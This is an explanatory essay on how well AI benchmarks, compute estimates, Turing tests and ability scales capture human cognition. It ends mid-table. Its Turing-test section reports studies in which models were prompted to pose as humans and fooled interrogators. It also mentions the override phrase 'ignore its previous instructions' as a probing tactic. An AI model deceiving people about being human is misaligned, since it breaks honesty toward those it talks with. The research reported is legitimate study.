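# Which aspects of human cognition AI performance measures capture and which they miss

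## How do forecasters compare machine intelligence with human intelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do things people do by thinking, such as translating a text or finding a proof. For decades, researchers, inventors and companies have tried to forecast when such machines will reach human level. The target is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that matches people across the range of cognitive abilities, although definitions vary. Such a forecast needs a way to put people and machines on one scale. Intelligence has no natural unit, so forecasters measure something they treat as a proxy for it. Most of these proxies fall into five groups.

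Some forecasters compare computing power. They estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to do the brain's work, then extend the trend in computer prices to predict the year when that much power will become cheap.

Imitation tests measure whether a machine can pass for a person. The computer pioneer Alan Turing proposed the best-known one, the Turing test, in 1950. A judge exchanges text messages with an unseen human and machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes the test as the primary benchmark for machine intelligence since 1950. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has a public bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor on whether a machine will pass by 2029.

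A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers run a system on, say, a few thousand exam questions and count the correct answers. To compare the result with human performance, they need a human baseline, the score of a specified group of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. Headlines about AI "beating humans" tend to come from these comparisons.

Ability scales, which borrow from psychology, score each ability separately instead of giving one total. Together, the scores form a cognitive profile. Hernández-Orallo's *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* lists 14 abilities meant to apply to both people and machines, including memory, visual processing, understanding and controlling emotion, and modelling other minds.

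The last family of comparisons is based on the work a system can do. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A narrower version measures a system's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the system completes with a stated probability.

Many published dates for human-level AI come from surveys of experts. These surveys collect opinions about when machines will reach a threshold defined by one of the five families of measures, so they are not a sixth family.

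### Counting the brain's operations

The hardware comparison looks the most objective of the five, because it ends in a physical quantity. The roboticist Hans Moravec began with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood its job unusually well, and robot-vision programs already did something similar, so he could ask how much computing the same job cost a machine. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives the working. The retina reports edges and motion at about a million points in the image, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such detection. Hence:

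1,000,000 points × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1,000 million instructions per second (1,000 MIPS)

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Hence:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second

The first line rests on things engineers had built. The second assumes that a given volume of brain does as much computing as the same volume of retina, and the choice of ratio makes a large difference. Moravec puts the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion. Scaling by those counts gives a ratio of 1,000 and an answer of 10¹² operations per second, a hundred times lower than scaling by volume. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that his earlier work scaled by neuron count and got 10 trillion operations per second (10¹³), presumably from different cell counts. The retina therefore gives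 three different estimates for the brain, and nothing in the retina shows which is right.

Kurzweil counted connections between neurons. Writing in 2001, Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

Kurzweil called the figure "conservatively high" and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023. The *SingularityisNear Appendix* (2005), from his later book, halves the estimate to 10¹⁶ but keeps the same year. Kurzweil believed that computing power per dollar was doubling every year, so a tenfold error in the brain estimate would move the date by only a little over three years. Forecasters who reasoned this way could therefore feel confident about the decade even if their brain estimate was badly wrong.

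The most thorough review of estimates of the brain's computing power is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after he consulted more than 30 experts. Carlsmith counts in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where each operation is one arithmetic step on numbers stored in a computer's version of scientific notation. His main method also starts from the connections between neurons, called synapses. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, and a signal crosses each one about 0.1 to 1 times per second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ crossings per second. He allows between 1 and 100 FLOP per crossing, with the higher figure covering learning and other complications, and so estimates 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

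Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. Kurzweil's figure falls within the 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ range, but it assumes a firing rate hundreds of times higher than the one Carlsmith uses. Carlsmith thinks many of the older estimates set that rate too high. He gives Moravec's method less weight, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

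The estimates depend on how much of the brain's biology matters to what it does, which is disputed. The low figures are about right if each neuron does little more than add up its inputs and fire, but they could be far too low if the chemistry inside each cell contributes to thinking. Carlsmith cites one set of estimates that runs from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a coarse model to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that tracks single molecules. Neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and several of the experts he interviewed said that opinions about it, sometimes including their own, are partly shaped by gut feeling or training.

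According to Nvidia, one of its current Rubin processors performs 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI work. Rubin is in wide use. Shilov (2026) reported in November, in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, that the Vera Rubin line had brought in $20 billion in its first quarter.

| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | Rubin processors needed |
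|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end of range | 10¹³ | 1/400 |
| Moravec, scaled by size | 10¹⁴ | 1/40 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 1/4 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 5 |
| Carlsmith, high end of range | 10¹⁷ | 25 |
| Carlsmith, unlikely to need more | 10²¹ | 250,000 |

These comparisons are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. Moravec counted instructions, Kurzweil counted "calculations" in connections and Carlsmith counted FLOPs, and these units can't be converted exactly into one another. The chip's figure also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Nvidia quotes 5 × 10¹⁶ for the same processor with 4-bit numbers, assuming the chip can skip many zeros. Depending on which figure is used, a single Rubin has either a fifth or two and a half times the computing power that Kurzweil estimated for the brain.

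The comparison also changes when it is based on memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100,000 gigabytes in total. A Rubin processor matches 40 brains in operations per second by Moravec's estimate, but its 288 gigabytes of memory are only about 1/350 of what he allowed for one brain. Carlsmith also warns that a machine with enough FLOP/s would still have to meet other constraints, including memory.

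These forecasts were fairly accurate about hardware. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected cheap machines to have enough power to match the brain in the 2020s. He had earlier estimated that a $10,000 computer would perform 10¹³ operations per second by about 2020 or 2030, and in 2020 Carlsmith cited a $10,000 processor that performed 10¹⁴. Kurzweil's date looks early by the same measure, since $1,000 in 2020 bought about 10¹³ operations per second, a two-thousandth of his estimate for the human brain.

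But a correct forecast of the hardware date doesn't answer the question about intelligence. Operations per second describe the hardware's speed, regardless of the program it runs. The same Rubin processor, running at the same rate, can simulate weather, hold a conversation or multiply random numbers. Moravec's and Kurzweil's calculations don't include language, planning or sympathy, so they can't show that a machine has those abilities. If a performance measure is a procedure that turns what an AI system does into a score, the hardware comparison does not strictly qualify, because it scores a system that has not yet done anything.

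The small worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet in 2020 Carlsmith reported that nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the real animal across a wide range of contexts. He did not think a shortage of computing power was the main obstacle, because researchers did not know what to compute.

Machine learning lets developers build a system without fully knowing how it should work, because they train it on examples. But training can take far more computation than running the system. One image-recognition network in Carlsmith's review uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. The computation needed to run a brain-scale system may therefore be a small part of the total, and an estimate of it doesn't show which training would produce which ability.

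The forecasters mostly recognized that human-level intelligence requires more than processing power. Kurzweil wrote that hardware capacity was "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and his idea of human level included musical aptitude, moving through the physical world and responding appropriately to emotion. Moravec argued that computing power set the pace of AI, which leaves room for a mind to need other things as well. Retellings could omit this qualification. *Preparing for the Singularity* (Leonhard, 2016) gives 2025 as Kurzweil's date for machines passing the processing power of one human brain, then goes straight on to a moment when machines may move beyond their original programming.

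### What a "human-level" score compares

Benchmarks avoid the main weakness of the hardware comparison because they score what a system does. The difficulty is instead on the human side of the comparison.

In spring 2024, under a headline saying that AI now beats humans at basic tasks, the journal *Nature* reported that systems such as ChatGPT nearly matched or exceeded people in reading comprehension, image classification and competition-level mathematics. Its evidence was a chart in that year's AI Index, an annual survey from Stanford University. The current edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), has a similar chart. For each benchmark, the chart shows the performance of the year's best model as a percentage of the "established human baseline", so 105% means that the model performed 5% better than the baseline.

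The image test behind the headline is ImageNet, in which a program names the object in a photograph. The chart uses the "top-5" version, which gives the program credit if the right label is among its five best guesses. In the reading test, SQuAD 2.0, the program is given a short passage and a question, and must pick out the words that answer the question or report that the passage contains no answer. Both tasks are much narrower than the terms "image classification" and "reading comprehension" suggest.

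Like the chart's labels, its 100% line leaves out important details about the human comparison. *Scientific American* writes that a vision model in 2015 did better than "estimated human performance" in classifying objects, but that estimate depends on which people were chosen and the conditions they were tested under. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, says developers should disclose how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers should also describe the test conditions, including the resources participants could use, and any differences from the test the AI took. They should justify any summary figure that is neither the mean nor the same measure used for the model.

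The choice of human baseline can decide whether a model appears to beat humans. Suppose a model answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly, and five people score 70, 80, 85, 90 and 95. Their average is 84, so the model scores 107% of the human baseline and a journalist can truthfully write that it beats humans. If the baseline is the best of the five, the model scores only 95%. A majority vote of the five people's answers often scores higher than most of the individuals, so using it as the baseline would also lower the model's percentage.

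Qualifications matter most on specialised tests. On a set of doctoral-level science questions, "human" might mean a chemist answering chemistry questions or the same chemist answering particle physics questions, which would give very different baselines. Pay also affects the score, because people who earn a fixed sum per question make more money by hurrying, so their errors partly reflect the pay scheme. Permitted aids matter too. People with a search engine will do better on a test of knowledge than people without one, while the model they are compared with has been trained on an enormous amount of text. None of these choices is wrong in itself, but each sets the 100% mark at a different level of human performance, and the chart shows only one of those levels.

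The 2026 AI Index reports that the best systems meet or exceed the human baseline on ImageNet and on two broad language tests, SuperGLUE and MMLU. They also do so on tests designed to be harder, including GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether systems can repair real software, performance rose from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. When scores cluster near the top of a benchmark, a condition known as saturation, the benchmark can no longer separate one system from another and has little further use for tracking progress.

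Faulty questions make high scores harder to interpret. If the official answer to a question is wrong, a person who answers correctly loses a point, so mistakes in the answer key may partly explain why a human baseline is 95% rather than 100%. Stanford HAI reports rates of invalid questions from 2% on the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. However, the axis of the chart behind the 42% figure is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of genuine faults among the 50 items that a detection method ranks as most suspicious. If that is what it means here, the figure does not imply that 42% of the whole test is faulty.

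### From the score to the ability

Even if the baseline is sound and the questions are good, the headline still rests on an inference from "scores higher on SQuAD" to "reads better". Psychologists call the ability a test is meant to measure, such as reading comprehension, the construct. Hernández-Orallo describes abilities as usually latent variables, meaning they can't be observed directly, and tests as the instruments for measuring them. Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects the ability.

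Two weeks after the headline "AI now beats humans at basic tasks" appeared, a Substack essay named after it disputed the claim. The essay argues that beating people on a benchmark is different from beating them at the general ability the benchmark is named for, and it gives four reasons. The test questions may have been in the system's training data. The training data may have included many similar questions, so the system could match patterns where a person would reason. The system may also find a shortcut: one program that had learned to identify malignant skin cancers in photographs used the presence of a ruler as an important cue. And benchmark scores may not correlate with real-world performance as they do for people.

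This last reason explains why a test can work well for humans and badly for machines. A person who does well on a reading test can usually also summarise a letter or notice that an instruction makes no sense, so an employer can reasonably infer these abilities from the score. Hernández-Orallo points out that groupings of abilities based on human populations may put quite different things under one heading only because they are correlated in humans. They may not be correlated in machines. Computers played chess at a superhuman level by the late 1990s, but they took about another twenty years, and completely different methods, to reach human level at Go, a game that looks similar to a human player.

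Contamination and shortcuts are reasons to doubt a particular score until someone has checked it, but they do not show that the system lacks the ability. When systems do well on one new test after another, including tests designed to be hard for AI, shortcuts become less likely to explain all of the results. Even then, a high score on a test of one ability does not justify conclusions about another.

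A cognitive profile scores abilities separately, so it can show differences that a single total would hide. The 2026 AI Index reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, got 50.1% right against 90.1% for people. Hernández-Orallo's main criterion for listing two abilities separately is whether a system could conceivably master one while failing at the other. But a profile depends on the quality of its tests, and he concedes that it is hard to devise one that measures a single ability in every kind of subject, natural or artificial. The baseline and validity of every score need checking, whether the ability is emotion or reading.

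## What do critics say these comparisons leave out?

Critics of these comparisons often accept that a machine can do well on exams and games. They object that such tests miss much of human intelligence, including emotion, social understanding, physical experience and knowledge that nobody has written down. Kapor made this case in 2002 when he bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029.

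### The bet on the Turing test

Turing based his test on a parlour game. *Who are you?* (2026) describes the original version, in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with two hidden people, a woman and a man pretending to be her. Turing then proposed giving one of the parts to a machine. The five minutes and 70% often quoted as his pass mark come from a separate prediction about how well machines would do by around 2000. He left some details open, including how expert the interrogator should be, so anyone who runs the test has to decide them.

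Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, staked $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Kurzweil's website published the rules as KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). Each trial has one computer, three human "foils" who compete with it, and three judges who do not know the foils. Every judge interviews all four candidates by text message for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews per trial. The candidates may invent their life histories. To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

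- At least two of the three judges say that it is human.
- The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three foils.

A machine could therefore convince all three judges and still fail, because the people might have convinced them more.

Two hours is a long interview, but three judges are a very small sample. Suppose each judge independently has a 30% chance of taking a certain machine for a person. The chance that at least two of them do so is:

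3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216, or about 22%

A full session has at least three trials, and the rules don't specify how to combine their results. This fairly unconvincing machine has a 52% chance of meeting the first condition if one good trial is enough, but only a 1% chance if it has to succeed in all three. A committee with one member from each side and a third chosen by those two will have to settle such details.

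In KurzweilAI's *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college-entrance exam, or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because both rely on recalling facts. He thought an open-ended conversation would be far harder. He argued that people have bodies, and their physical surroundings shape what they know and who they are. He considered emotion at least as basic as cognition, because feelings limit what a person can think. People are also conscious. He argued that a computer has none of this and so can't have human experiences, and he thought "a smart judge bent on exposing it" would discover that by asking about them.

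Kapor also questioned where the machine would get its knowledge. Kurzweil expected it to read scanned books, but Kapor replied that people learn mainly from experience, and that most of what they know about perceiving, moving and feeling is tacit, meaning they can use it without being able to put it into words. A machine can't learn this knowledge from books if nobody has written it down.

In KurzweilAI's *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002), Kurzweil agreed with Kapor about emotion, and called perceiving and responding to it "the most complex thing that we do". He also agreed that most experience is not book learning, but thought that machines would have bodies and would learn by dealing with people. In a debate at MIT, which his site published as KurzweilAI's *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006), he said that a machine that was only very good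 at proving theorems and picking investments would fail the Turing test. A judge can ask about anything, so a machine that passes has to cope with jokes and affection too. In his opening argument for the bet with Kapor, he said that no set of tricks would let a machine without fully human intelligence pass a properly designed test.

Both men, then, thought emotion was central to human intelligence. They disagreed about whether a machine could learn to handle it.

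### Several kinds of intelligence

A 2014 newspaper interview with Kurzweil brought the 2029 date back into the news and drew replies from two other critics. Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, wrote in Robohub's *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (2014) that intelligence is not a single thing that creatures have more or less of. IQ tests measure analytical intelligence, but he considered emotional intelligence just as important, especially for making decisions. He added social intelligence, the ability to intuit what others believe and to empathise with them. He also argued that engineers would have to design a robot's body and mind together, that nobody knew how to do this, and that even a robot with the right design would need something like a childhood. He wrote that more computing power would not solve these problems, just as a large delivery of marble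 would not produce a cathedral.

The psychologist John Grohol replied to the same headlines in *Why Ray Kurzweil is Wrong* (2014). The first of his two arguments is that nobody can build a machine to replicate the mind because nobody knows how the brain works. This assumes that engineers must understand an ability before they can reproduce it, an assumption that machine learning has since weakened.

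His other argument is that computers do only what someone designed them to do. The machine that won *Jeopardy!* couldn't forecast the weather, solve a chess problem, say when to plant crops in the Mississippi delta or turn a knob to shut off the water. That was a fair description in 2014. A single language model can now discuss all of these tasks, but it would still need a robot to turn the knob.

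Grohol writes little about emotion in his post and nothing about therapy, though one might expect a psychologist to cover both. Other writers do discuss therapy. *Psychotherapy in the Year 2045*, a humorous column for therapists, cites him as saying that it's futile to worry about AI replacing them in the therapy room.

Winfield's list resembles two theories in psychology, though he names neither. In 1983 Howard Gardner proposed that people have several separate intelligences. His original seven were linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). Part of his evidence came from brain injuries that destroy one ability and leave others intact. Robert Sternberg's 1985 theory divides intelligence into analytical, creative and practical intelligence. Practical intelligence draws heavily on tacit knowledge,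 such as what an experienced manager knows about getting a decision through a committee.

Psychologists who specialise in mental measurement have long objected to such theories because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman reported this in 1904, and a century of data has confirmed it. Psychologists summarise the shared part of the scores as a general factor, *g*. If the intelligences were separate, knowing a person's verbal score should be almost no help in predicting their spatial score, but it helps quite a lot. Musical and bodily skills are less closely tied to the rest, but Gardner's critics reply that these are better described as talents. Sternberg's critics argue that practical intelligence has not proved clearly separate from *g*, or as useful for predicting success at work as he claimed.

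But the general factor describes how scores vary together among people, who share a basic brain structure and a broadly similar upbringing. Machines share neither, so Hernández-Orallo's warning about groupings based on human populations applies here. It would make sense to test a machine's abilities one at a time even if Gardner is wrong about people.

### Four complaints in one

Suppose a chatbot gets an excellent score on a written nursing exam, and a critic replies that it still can't care for patients. The critic could mean any of four things:

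- The exam had no questions about comforting a frightened patient, so nobody has tested that ability.
- The exam had such questions, but they were multiple-choice, and a candidate could pick the kindest-sounding answer without being able to comfort anyone.
- The chatbot comforts people well under test conditions but fails on a ward, where the patient is hard of hearing and the notes are wrong.
- The chatbot comforts patients on the ward as well as any nurse, but feels nothing for them.

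Each complaint requires different evidence. Researchers can write a test for a missing ability, redesign a bad test, or run a trial on a real hospital ward, but none of these would answer the criticism that a chatbot feels nothing.

The critics of 2002 and 2014 moved between these complaints without saying so. Grohol's example of the knob concerned an ability that a text conversation doesn't test. He also thought the Turing test was a bad one because an "incredibly dumb" computer could fool the judges, and that its criteria had almost no connection with the real world, which is a doubt about practice. Kapor's remark that computers have no feelings or awareness is about experience.

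The criticism that these comparisons leave out embodiment can combine several claims. Turing chose text messages partly to separate people's physical capacities from their intellectual ones, so his test omits balance and dexterity by design, and critics who say it doesn't measure them are right. Winfield made a stronger claim, that human-like intelligence needs a body. If he is correct, a machine without one should differ noticeably from a human in some way, perhaps in conversation.

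Tacit knowledge raises a similar pair of questions. The computer scientist Peter Denning returned to the subject in a 2026 book, *Turing's Mistake*. According to the headline of TechNews' *圖靈假設一開始就錯了？* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the book, he believes AI can never master such knowledge. A written exam may well fail to sample it, but whether a machine can acquire it is a separate question, and Kapor's prediction offers one way to check.

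### What has happened to Kapor's prediction

In June 2014 the organisers of a competition announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014) reported that Kurzweil, who had bet $20,000 that a machine would pass the test, declined to claim the money.

Better evidence came with large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had people talk for five minutes with either a person or a machine. Participants judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, not far below the rate for real humans, which was only 67%.

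A judge who talks to only one partner has to compare it with a remembered idea of how people talk. Jones and Bergen (2026) used a harder arrangement in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The interrogator talks to a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, then chooses between them. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who took turns as interrogators and human witnesses. After exclusions, there were 1,023 games of up to five minutes.

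The language models received one of two sets of instructions. The short version told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and supplied some background, such as recent news. The "persona" version also told it to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. In a second experiment, 205 online workers played 396 15-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 instead.

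| System | Instructions | Minutes | Games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 5 | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 5 | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Short | 5 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Short | 5 | 36% |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 5 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Short | 5 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Persona | 15 | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 15 | 56% |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 15 | 17% |

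Guessing would produce a score of 50%, so any machine could pass if the interrogators were careless. ELIZA's low scores count against that explanation, because they show that the interrogators could spot a weak imitation. Interrogators who chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time were picking up a real difference between the two witnesses and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen suggest that the machine fitted people's expectations of a human better than the actual humans did. They add that the humans might have done as well if someone had also told them to play an introverted 19-year-old.

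Extra time made less difference than one might expect. LLaMa, the only language model in both experiments, scored 65% against online workers in five-minute games and 56% in fifteen-minute games. With about 150 games in each condition, a drop of that size could easily be chance.

Kapor expected a judge to expose the machine by asking about human experience, but in the transcripts such questions were among the least effective that interrogators tried. Jones and Bergen point out that the models' training text contains a lot about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. People have evidently written down far more of their experience than Kapor thought, or at least enough for a machine to get through a short conversation. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, although few tried either.

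The results also count against Kurzweil's claim that only a machine with fully human intelligence could pass the test. Interrogators asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in half of the games, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they gave reasons for their verdicts, they most often mentioned style, such as a typo. Some correctly chose the human because that witness didn't know something. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness more directly than intelligence. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but are less good at working out what that would take, which is why they needed the persona.

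Both men could answer that this was not their test. An interrogator in the longer experiment had 15 minutes for two witnesses together, while a judge in the bet has two hours for each candidate. The interrogators were students and online workers with no reward for being right, while the bet lets the committee choose the judges, and it could appoint experts. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing, and argues that there is no single Turing test for a machine to pass. Most of the published games were closer to friendly conversation, with small talk in 61% of them. The median five-minute game had eight messages, and nobody can infer from such a short chat how a machine would do against Kapor's smart judge, who would spend two hours trying to expose it.

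Other researchers have varied the format. In May 2026 a Finnish team ran a version in which the judge sent each question to a person and a language model and compared their written answers. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that the model passed in Finnish, a much smaller language than English, though only 36 people completed the experiment. Speech was harder for machines. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), from February, human judges correctly classified 84% of the spoken dialogues between a person and a machine. Because the bet allows only text, the computer doesn't have to pass a spoken test, which systems of that time usually failed. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) went beyond conversation in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*. They ran 72,191 imitation tests on six tasks, including captioning images, associating words and estimating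 colours, and found that the gap between people and AI was narrowing.

The bet is still open, and its page showed no outcome in April 2026. Kurzweil can call for a session before the final one in 2029 if he raises the money for it. In October 2025, users answering Barnett's (2020) question on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a computer an 85% chance of passing under the bet's terms. The small number of judges may still be a problem. One user discussing the bet on the prediction-market page *AGI When?* suggested that the committee might want more data than two verdicts out of three.

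Some researchers object to using human-like intelligence as the yardstick for AI at all. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a Cambridge University centre, describes their August article in *Science*.

### Can a score show that a machine feels anything?

In 2026 the biologist Richard Dawkins spent three days talking with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and became convinced that it was conscious. "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are," he told it, according to *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*. He argued that such models now pass the Turing test easily and that sceptics were changing the standard after models had met it.

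A score can't show whether a system has experiences, because it depends only on what the system does. Two systems that gave exactly the same answers would get the same score, even if only one of them had experiences.

John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is the best-known attempt to show that two systems can behave alike when only one of them understands. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book to answer questions in Chinese. His answers are sensible, so people outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but he understands none of it. David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, made a related argument in a debate with Kurzweil at MIT. A person could carry out any program by hand, one step at a time, and Gelernter could not see how doing so would create a new conscious being.

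Functionalists reply that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. On this view, pain is the state that injury usually causes and that makes a creature withdraw, complain and avoid the same thing next time. Anything with the right internal organisation would be in pain, whether it was made of neurons or chips. Kurzweil took a similar position at MIT, saying that consciousness emerges from a complex system and does not depend on the material. He argued that the rules in Searle's room would have to be immensely complex, and that we sense nothing in there understands Chinese because we picture a small program. A single part of the room need not understand Chinese, just as we don't expect a single neuron to understand it.

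Functionalism gives a serious reason to think that a machine could be conscious, but it doesn't make a test score a measure of consciousness. The theory is about what happens between the question and the answer, and a score covers only the answer. A machine could in principle store a reply to every possible conversation of a given length and look each one up. It would talk as well as a person does, with nothing inside that resembles a person's thinking. A functionalist who wanted to know whether a machine felt pain would therefore have to study how it works as well as how it behaves.

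People face the same problem with one another, but other people have similar bodies and brains, so it is reasonable to suppose that similar behaviour has similar causes. Kurzweil noted that this shared assumption breaks down outside our own species, which is why people still argue about animals. Language models add a further difficulty because they have learned from human descriptions of feelings, so a model could produce a moving account of grief whether or not it felt any.

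The objection is right that scores cannot show whether a machine is conscious, and Turing did not claim they could. In a passage of his 1950 paper that appears in *The Turing Test at 75 (with ChatGPT)* (2025), he granted that consciousness was mysterious but did not think he had to solve the mystery to answer his question. Kurzweil agreed that nobody could build a consciousness detector without relying on some philosophical assumption.

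Whether a machine has experiences matters less to a forecaster than it may seem to. If a task requires experience, machines without it will fail, and a good test of the task will reveal the failure. Otherwise, they can succeed without feeling anything. Either way, the forecaster can ask what a machine does without asking what it feels. Kapor bet that a machine without human experience could not imitate someone who has it. Results from short conversations have gone against him so far, but those from a two-hour interrogation might not. Winfield, despite his doubts about 2029, conceded that a robot as smart as a human would not have to be conscious.

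Experience matters much more to the question of how people should treat machines. Kurzweil observed that our moral and legal systems rest on consciousness, because they are concerned with suffering. If a machine can suffer, switching it off or making it work without rest may wrong it, however poorly it does on exams. Someone who judges moral status by performance could overlook that wrong, or could conclude that a machine that can't suffer has the same moral claim because it scores well.

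Whether a chatbot can feel also affects what its care means to the person who receives it. A dying patient might become calmer after talking to a chatbot, and a trial could measure that effect without showing whether the chatbot feels anything. But many patients also want to know that someone is sorry they are dying. A nurse who says so may be tired or may not mean it, but she is at least capable of being sorry, and no trial of the chatbot's performance can show that the chatbot is too.

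## How much of human cognition do the broadest ability scales cover?

If a critic objects that nobody has tested whether a machine can comfort a frightened patient, anyone can check what the tests cover. Most benchmarks leave out comforting because their designers meant to measure something narrower. The objection is more serious if it also applies to measures designed to cover all of human cognition.

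Three groups published broad measures of AI ability between June 2025 and March 2026. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, rates AI from level 1 to 5 on nine scales. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, score a system out of 100 on ten abilities. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose ranking a system against a large sample of adults on ten "faculties".

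### The AGI score and the theory behind it

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They turn that phrase into a list of abilities using Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad and narrow ones. Raymond Cattell distinguished reasoning about new problems from accumulated knowledge in the 1940s, John Horn added further abilities, and John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test results in 1993.

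CHC theorists identify abilities by factor analysis. They give many tests to a large group of people and measure how strongly each pair of scores correlates. Suppose two vocabulary tests correlate at 0.7, as do two tests of rotating shapes in the head, but each vocabulary test correlates with each rotation test at only 0.3. One explanation is that the vocabulary tests draw on one ability, the rotation tests draw on another, and all four share something more general. Repeating this analysis over a century of tests has produced a hierarchy, with the general factor *g* at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. They write that by the 2000s, almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals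 followed its design, explicitly or implicitly.

Factor analysis has limits that matter more for machines than for people. It can only sort tests that psychologists have already written, and they have written far more tests of vocabulary than of the ability to console someone. It also depends on differences between people. Nearly all adults know that a glass bottle dropped on concrete will probably break, so a question about it hardly distinguishes between them and can't reveal an ability. A machine might still get it wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues include this question under common sense, so they adapted the theory for machines.

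Each of their ten abilities contributes up to 10% of the total. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | Some of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, proofreading | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
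| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, theory of mind, planning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and rearranging words, sounds and images | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and making images, mental rotation | 0% | 4% |
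| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, musical judgement | 0% | 6% |
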